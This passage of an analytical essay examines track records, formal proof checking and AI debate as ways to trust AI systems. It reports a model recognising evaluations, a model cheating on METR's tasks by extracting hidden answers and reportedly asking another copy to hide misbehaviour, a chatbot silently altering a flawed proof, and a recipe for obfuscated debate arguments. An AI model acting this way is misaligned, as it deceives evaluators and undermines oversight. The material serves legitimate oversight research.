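Go provides the clearest warning about unfamiliar cases. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. It had beaten an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Twenty straight wins are consistent with a loss rate of up to 14 percent against such players, but nobody doubted that these programs were superhuman.

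Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies while planning its own moves. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The program was weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo by steering games toward positions in which KataGo's stones formed a large ring, which KataGo then let it capture whole. It still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

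KataGo's earlier victories were good evidence of how it would do against opponents who were trying to play well, and such opponents rarely build these rings. A system's failure rate depends on the cases it is given, and here somebody had searched for cases where KataGo would fail. People who stand to gain from a system's mistakes, such as a tax evader facing a model that selects returns for audit, have a motive to do the same.

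In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness, and none removed it. KataGo's developer had started some of the program's practice games from ring positions, after which it never lost to the original adversary. When the researchers trained that adversary a little more, its win rate went from zero back up to 92 percent. They then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, beat this copy in 81 percent of games when the copy used a modest amount of search. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either.

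After each of the first two defences, the program almost always beat the attacks it had practised against, but that record was a poor guide to how it would handle the next attack. A beginner can learn to defend a ring of stones from a short explanation. Someone who understood how KataGo judged whether a ring was safe might have predicted where it would fail, but no one could have predicted that from a list of its victories. These experiments are a few years old and concern programs that learned by playing against themselves. They show that a program with a superhuman record can make a blunder no amateur would make, but not that every capable system has such a weakness.

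Cases can also change without an adversary. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that, in the 2024 round of CASP, the field predicted the overall fold of every single-domain target correctly. Yet most entries got one target badly wrong, apparently because the laboratory had used only a fragment of the natural protein and the fragment folded differently. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that, for complexes of several molecules, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

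Using a system can change the cases it is applied to. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. This was correct under existing practice, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low, and the model's predictions for them would have become wrong despite its excellent record.

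### Results that come too late

CASP's assessors get their answers within months. But a bank, like the city that refused the cleaner, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans, so its record covers only those it accepted. It could find out by lending to a random few of those it would normally turn down, although this costs money. Other decisions can't be fully checked against later results. A court can find out whether a released prisoner reoffends, but nothing that happens later will show whether the sentence was fair. People would have to judge that by the reasons for the sentence, and a track record can't replace those reasons.

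Results can also come too late to be useful. The doubts about metformin took decades to settle, but the drug stayed the same. Developers often replace an AI model within months, so a five-year record may describe a system that is no longer used. The forum then has to decide how much to rely on the old model's record when judging the new one, because close relatives can differ in the one respect that matters, as metformin and phenformin do.

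A track record of rare disasters would require too many trials. Knowing that a failure rate is below 0.3 percent may be enough for sorting letters, but not for a system whose failure could kill thousands of people, and nobody could run three million trials to establish a much lower limit. Engineers at nuclear plants get around this by breaking a possible accident into more common events, such as a stuck valve followed by a dead pump, and combining their measured rates. But they must understand how the parts affect one another, and a track record was supposed to let the forum do without that kind of understanding. Where possible, a forum may do better to check each output directly, as mathematicians can with machine-checked proofs.

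### Tests that a system can recognise

A clean record is evidence of reliability because an unreliable system would probably have failed at least once. This no longer holds if the system behaves well whenever it detects a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction *q* of its tests and never fails those, but fails the others as often as it fails in real use. After *n* clean tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use becomes about 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). If it recognises nine tests in ten, a thousand clean tests provide only as much evidence as a hundred unrecognised ones, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use.

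AI researchers call this kind of recognition evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six models whose internal workings can be inspected. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a conversation with a real user and the other with an evaluator, and measured the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two. They then used this difference to distinguish ordinary users' messages from honesty-test questions. Given a random message and a random test question, they could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time in every model, using its best-performing layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

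Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model and had another AI system look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. The internal signal also barely predicted which responses would contain such signs. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity toward the evaluation side, its responses generally mentioned testing more often, which suggests that the signal has some connection with what the model writes.

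These findings are limited because test questions differ in style from everyday messages, and the signal may partly reflect that difference. The study also measured whether models mention being tested, not whether they behave better during tests. Still, it gives evaluators a reason not to estimate *q* by counting how often a model remarks on the test. The remarks alone can be enough to stop an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

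METR (2026), an independent tester of AI systems, met a related problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

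The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Scoring them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

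A time horizon is meant to be an observed result that a forum can use without following the system's reasoning. But to score this one, METR had to look at how the model had reached its answers and decide which deserved credit. A forum that saw only which tasks ended in a correct answer would have had the largest figure and no reason to doubt it.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly easy to see, since OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. It says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. From the outside, a model that has stopped cheating could have the same clean record as one that has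 learned to hide it. METR says telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. A drug regulator, by contrast, can demand a manufacturer's trial data and keep the drug off the market until it receives the data.

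## The view that verification can replace comprehension

A forum can sometimes check a decision directly instead of relying on the system's track record on other decisions. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found the factors or how often he had been wrong before.

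Those who think verification can replace comprehension expect checking to work far beyond arithmetic. Wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a weak judge can hold a far stronger reasoner to a standard without following its reasoning. The judge needs a specification, which states exactly what the output should achieve, and a way to test the output against it. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test can make its track record worthless, but it gains nothing by this when the answer itself is checked, because a multiplication is right or wrong whatever the system does elsewhere.

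Many conclusions cannot be checked so easily. Nobody knows a quick test that would show AlphaGo's move 37 was good, for example. Mathematical proofs are the best case for verification, because every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Defenders of track records can accept the pessimist's claim that a forum cannot judge reasons it cannot follow, since they judge results instead. Proof checking challenges that claim because it tests the reasons themselves. The forum then knows that the reasons support the conclusion, even if none of its members can say how.

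### A small theorem and the program that checks it

Lean dates from 2013, when Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft so that programmers could prove their code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians took it up because of what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck: no researcher can personally verify every result. They have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. A very small theorem, adapted from *Lean (proof assistant)*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, is enough to show how the checking works:

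```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the first line is the claim that, given a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", we can conclude "*q* and *p*". In Lean, a proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair made up of a proof of *p* (here *h.left*) and a proof of *q* (here *h.right*). The second line proves the claim by reversing this pair. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks what the new pair proves. Because the proof of *q* now comes first and the proof of *p* second, the pair proves "*q* and *p*", as the first line requires, and the kernel accepts it. The kernel would have rejected the pair in its original order.

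The kernel has a fairly short list of rules of this kind, and it applies the same rules to a proof with millions of steps. Mathematicians usually give Lean instructions called tactics, which build the proof for them, and one tactic can find the proof above without help. A tactic may contain bugs, and a language model may have guessed, but the kernel checks a proof from either by the same rules. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

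### The four-colour theorem

Long before Lean existed, philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and argued that every map must contain at least one of them. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest possible counterexample, which means that no counterexample exists.

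Thomas Tymoczko objected in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians can normally look through a proof and see that it works, a property Tymoczko calls surveyability. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so people who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence about a machine, much as physicists rely on their instruments. He illustrates this with a story about a genius among Martian mathematicians, Simon, whose arguments become too long for anyone else to follow. Eventually the others accept a theorem just because Simon says it is true. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same logical form, although he granted that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

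He was right that confidence in such a theorem rests partly on evidence about machines. How much this should worry us depends on how much machinery we have to trust. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for this one purpose, along with long arguments worked out by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that was checked in full by Coq, another proof assistant, whose kernel had already been tested on many unrelated proofs. Simon's colleagues had only his word, but if he had written out every step in a language that a proof assistant could check, each of them could have run their own checker.

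People also rely on checkers when a proof's author understands it. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own theorems, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to slides by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. The real parts of these points determine how far estimates of the number of primes can be off. For example, a standard formula gives about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, an error of 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, such errors have a guaranteed limit, even for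 numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

On Friday, 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on his website that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page note and 14 archive files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that he thought it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty" and decided to present only the Lean code. He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated that figure as fact, and he later apologised, saying it was a joke.

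Alpöge could give only part of the grounds himself. The Hindustan Times reports that he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how long the series had to be. But he added in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubts.

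The newspaper expected reviewers to need weeks, but they took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its library, declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November. They applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, had published eight days before Alpöge's release.

One criterion is that the formal statement must be the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. If the library had used 0 there, the formal hypothesis would have been false simply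 because 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. Loeffler and Stoll discuss this danger, and Mathlib's version of the hypothesis excludes *s* = 1.

The library must also compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and each obtained the same file of raw proof steps. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, cites a public log kept by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland in which all 175,187 modules compiled.

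The third criterion is that the code must prove the vetted statement, not something that merely resembles it. A large library could, for example, define its own zeta function under the familiar name. *MENTA v6* (2025), a post on a Lean forum, announced a complete formal proof of an equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user quoted a line of the code that was labeled in a comment as a placeholder for the zeta function. To rule this out in Alpöge's case, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independently written tools then confirmed that the hypothesis in that file was identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library.

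Finally, the proof itself must be valid. Lean has had bugs, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The communities ran Lean's official kernel and several of these alternatives. Two of the checkers, *con-leche* and *con-ron*, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked from an exported record of the proof's steps, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

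There were grounds for that last precaution. Rute (2025) had argued on the same forum that people needed a checker they could safely use in adversarial situations, such as checking AI-generated proofs. Rewarding a system for proofs that pass can also reward it for exploiting flaws in the checker, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already cheated on METR's software tasks.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the official kernel had checked the exported proof by 21 November, but the Russian report says that a re-check by that kernel was still running on the 22nd. The discrepancy may only reflect a second run, and several other checkers had finished by then in any case. Understanding AI, a newsletter, concluded that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That leaves out mistakes in the statement, which no checker would catch. Still, a mistake is unlikely in a definition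 that experts had examined before the proof existed.

Further evidence came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version that proves the same five main theorems and also passes independent checks, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 26 working days instead of sixteen years, though mathematicians have only begun to work out what the lines mean. By the end of the month, nobody had substantiated a fundamental error. Checking people's work can take longer. Alessandro Masullo released a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, on the same day as Alpöge, and mathematicians were still reading it after the checkers had finished with 17 million lines. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports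 that Masullo called the draft incomplete.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, says that the institute will consider an award once formal verification is complete. The Lean and Mathlib communities already consider it complete, so Bridson may have a broader process in mind. The Greek site Gazzetta.gr, in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη έλυσε μαθηματικό πρόβλημα*, lists the institute's conditions as suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by experts. A check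 by Lean's kernel can make acceptance more likely, but experts still have to decide what they are willing to accept.

### A correct theorem with the wrong paper

The Riemann proof was an easy case in one respect, since Alpöge published no written argument that could disagree with the code. OpenAI published both on 8 September 2026, when it announced its solution to another Clay problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, with its speed growing without limit. OpenAI answered that it can, in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a long paper in ordinary mathematical language and described its Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called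 the announcement a milestone, but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the code and the paper do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) introduces the problem with a school-level example. The team gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and relies on both factors never being negative. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When the team asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

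In OpenAI's work they found subtler differences. One lemma reverses a kind of differentiation and has to show that the result stays smooth. To control the first *m* derivatives of the result, the paper assumes control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the corresponding Lean theorem assumes *m* + 5 and so proves less. The paper's argument also adds up terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the code uses inverse fourth powers. Elsewhere, the paper limits the effect of pressure at a distance *R* using only the size of a velocity difference. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies, and its proof splits the calculation differently. Neither bound can easily be turned into the other.

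Bastounis and colleagues argue only that, because the Lean code does not follow the paper, a successful Lean check of the code does not guarantee that the paper's argument works. They accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs.

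The mismatches may be harmless. Lean's proof goes through with the weaker estimate, so the theorem does not need the stronger one. Two examples are also too few to show how much of a paper of more than 120 pages differs from the code. But Lean checked only the code, so a single unfaithful step in the paper is enough to break the guarantee for its argument. The paper is where a mathematician would look for the grounds, and it is what OpenAI will give someone who asks why flows can break down.

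Mismatches like these are predictable given how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system writes a Lean version, runs the kernel, and revises until the kernel accepts the proof. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, which encourages the system to work around a wrong step in the written argument rather than report it. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because someone then has to check that translation. The same applies to the long expositions of the Riemann proof that people have begun to produce with AI's help.

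Verification also requires access to the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Clay problem. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians therefore cannot check it, and the company's success with other problems does not change that.

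### What the checker cannot decide

A specification can also look ordinary and be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines a number *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. A careful translator would object that *r* does not exist. But a standard Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes *n* equal 0 and *r* equal 1, and Lean accepts the equation. Nothing in the output would show a reader that the textbook's *n* and *r* do not exist.

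They then prove that no program can detect every case of this kind. Detecting them all is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve even that problem in general. The result rules out a method that works for all definitions, but people can still settle particular ones, as they did for the zeta function. It also gives no reason to think that human translators have a general method.

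In practice, the more common danger is that nobody qualified reads the formal statements. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations. Every declaration had passed Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. According to Meta's paper, it had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books, but when Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through that book, he could not find one that was accurate. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but had used other AI systems for most of that work.

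A checked proof can also rest on assumptions that nobody has checked. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean code takes three results from elsewhere as axioms. A reviewer confirmed the next day that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Somebody must still compare these axioms with the published theorems they are meant to represent. If an axiom is stronger than the published theorem, Lean can accept false conclusions derived from it without reporting an error.

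Checking a proof with a kernel also doesn't show whether the result matters. The kernel checks a proof of the theorem about *p* and *q* the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Understanding AI's count, and people have to choose which of them to spend time on.

### Software, trials and policy

Software is the field closest to mathematics, because a program either has a stated property or lacks it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, slides for a talk in March, that a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct "For every possible input." The theorem, which de Moura displayed at another talk in May, states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original at every compression level, as long as the data is smaller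 than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte.

This guarantee is very useful, and ordinary testing could not provide it. But even leaving aside the size limit, it is narrower than the word "correct" suggests. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or how the decompressor handles a malicious file. The AI system's code also passed zlib's test suite, which is some evidence on matters the theorem leaves out. The proof applies only to the Lean version, so it gives no guarantee to people who use the original C library.

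AI systems can write the specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies code, proposes properties the code should have and tries to prove them in Lean, with almost no human involvement. On three real projects, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. An engineer can reproduce the bugs, so they are valuable no matter who wrote the specification. The theorems are harder to use, because somebody has to read all of them to learn what the system has proved and which important properties it left out.

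In empirical science, experiments take the place of the kernel, as with AlphaFold's predictions. The specification is then whatever the researchers choose to measure, which may be the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats were a sign of danger and both drugs suppressed them. In a large trial, patients on the drugs then died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. The earlier studies were right that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but that was the wrong measure of whether they helped patients. An AI system that searched for drugs by the same standard could produce many more like them, each supported by a real experimental result.

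Medical advice can be partly verified. Suppose an AI system advises a man with early prostate cancer to have surgery instead of regular monitoring. His doctor can verify that the scans are his, that the proposed drugs don't interact, and that the dose is within the safe range. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to reject the advice, but they can't establish that the advice is good. Whether he should have surgery depends on how the tumour would have grown without it, which nobody will ever find out if he has the operation, and on how he weighs the risk of incontinence against the risk of dying of cancer. He may not have decided how to weigh those risks, so the doctor has no complete standard for checking the advice.

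In public policy, people often disagree about the specification. The city that refused the cleaner an emergency payment could publish its ranking model and prove that its software runs that model and no other. It could also prove that changing only an applicant's nationality never changes her score. These guarantees would protect her from some errors and some kinds of dishonesty, but they would not answer her objection to the way the city counts her relatives' loans, because the software might be carrying out that policy perfectly.

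Some reasonable demands even contradict one another. Suppose the city wants a score of 30 percent to mean a 30 percent risk of eviction for both private and council tenants. It also wants tenants who would keep their homes to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for tenants who would lose theirs. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no score can meet all three demands unless the two groups have the same eviction rate or the predictions are perfect. The city has to give up at least one demand before anyone can write the specification, and tenants who are worse off because of that choice can ask the council to defend it.

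## The view that AI systems can explain their reasoning to weaker overseers

When nobody can write a complete specification, someone has to judge the answer itself, and that person may know far less than the system that produced it. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, hope that AI can help the judge. They think people cannot follow a system's reasoning because nobody has explained it to them properly. A system that can find an answer could also learn to explain it, or to expose the errors in another system's explanation.

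Supporters of this view can accept the pessimist's whole argument, including the premise that an account must let the forum judge the reasons. They deny only that the forum must remain unable to follow those reasons. Fan's commentary on AlphaGo's games is a small success in making a system's play easier to follow, but Fan was a strong player writing for other players. A general method would have to work when no human understands the answer beforehand, and when the system might gain by misleading its audience.

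### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead both systems to adopt it.

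Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this one line of argument, in which each debater has picked the strongest reply available, rather than a list of everything in favour of each place.

Counting prime numbers shows how this can let a weak judge settle a very large question. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks the second half. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16,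 Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to name 15 as the prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. Bob could have traced the extra prime to a single number wherever Alice had put it, and if she had told the truth, he would have found no error to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so checking a count up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

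The same idea suggests a test for AlphaGo's move 37. A novice cannot evaluate a Go program's move, but Irving and colleagues point out that another copy of the program can play the best reply, and the two copies can continue to the end of the game. The novice can then count the score. The result would settle whether the move was a winning one if both copies played perfectly, but is only evidence if they play very strongly. In either case, the novice still doesn't know what was good about the move.

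*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function will return the wrong value. Their dispute narrows to a call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. A human can look that up without reading the rest of the code. She then has grounds for deciding the disputed point, but she accepts everything else because an opponent with a strong motive to object didn't. That is a reason to rely on the code, much like a track record or a machine check.

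Irving and colleagues also designed debate mainly for training, after which the system can answer without any debate. A patient who received such an answer would have no more grounds for it than before, unless somebody repeated the debate in front of her.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them as they get larger. The judge in the theorem is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a single system gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, as Cole did with his two factors, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two systems debate in front of the same judge, and the number of rounds can grow with the problem, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.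 This class contains everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, and most researchers believe that it is much larger than NP. Formally, "yes" is the right answer to a question *q* exactly when

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

Here *H* is the judge's verdict, Alice makes the odd-numbered statements, and Bob makes the even-numbered ones. In words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then respond to whatever Bob says at each turn, so that the judge finally decides in her favour.

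The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments. They list several reasons for doubt, including that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may lose track of a long debate even if each step is simple. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

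Unfamiliar concepts are another difficulty. Suppose both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that Alice is wrong. But the judge has checked only the form of the inference, as Lean's kernel would, and has learned nothing about functors. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that much human reasoning uses complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise. In those cases, the judge has no such form to check.

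Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that the theorem shows only that a winning strategy exists, and that training may not find it. They also doubt that an AI system's main advantage will be computing power. AlphaFold seems to solve a very hard computational problem, but they think this is probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature. That kind of knowledge may be difficult to break into steps that a judge can check one at a time.

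Lechner and colleagues study what happens when the judge makes mistakes. In the standard version of their learning problem, a learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and if *k* of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes roughly *k* extra mistakes when *k* is large. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdict on one exchange, never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. In other cases, debaters learn the right answers after a few mistakes if they cooperate, but never learn them if they oppose each other. These are worst cases, so real training may go better, but the original theorem gives no reason to expect that.

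### A flaw that nobody can find

The best-known objection to debate came from Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make it work. In their trials with human debaters, mostly on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows that such a number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one of these two statements is false, but to say which, he would have to know roughly where the factors are. If he could keep doing this as Alice split up the range, he would eventually factor the number, which nobody knows how to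 do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

The judge cannot simply believe Bob when he says that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise she sees ten correct steps, just as she would if the whole argument were correct.

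Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find an error in it counts for more than his own failure to find the factors. They couldn't find any such difference in their physics examples, and they describe a general recipe for producing similar arguments:

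1. Start with an answer to defend, true or false.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and supports the answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way.

After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected so many substantial false ones that the answer is easy to derive from them. She never needs to know which of her claims are false.

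The honest debater can't always avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI system can become far too long when people must be able to judge every step. Human experts have the same problem. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90 percent sure of many things they could not prove with a written argument that a layperson could check.

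### Estimating instead of searching

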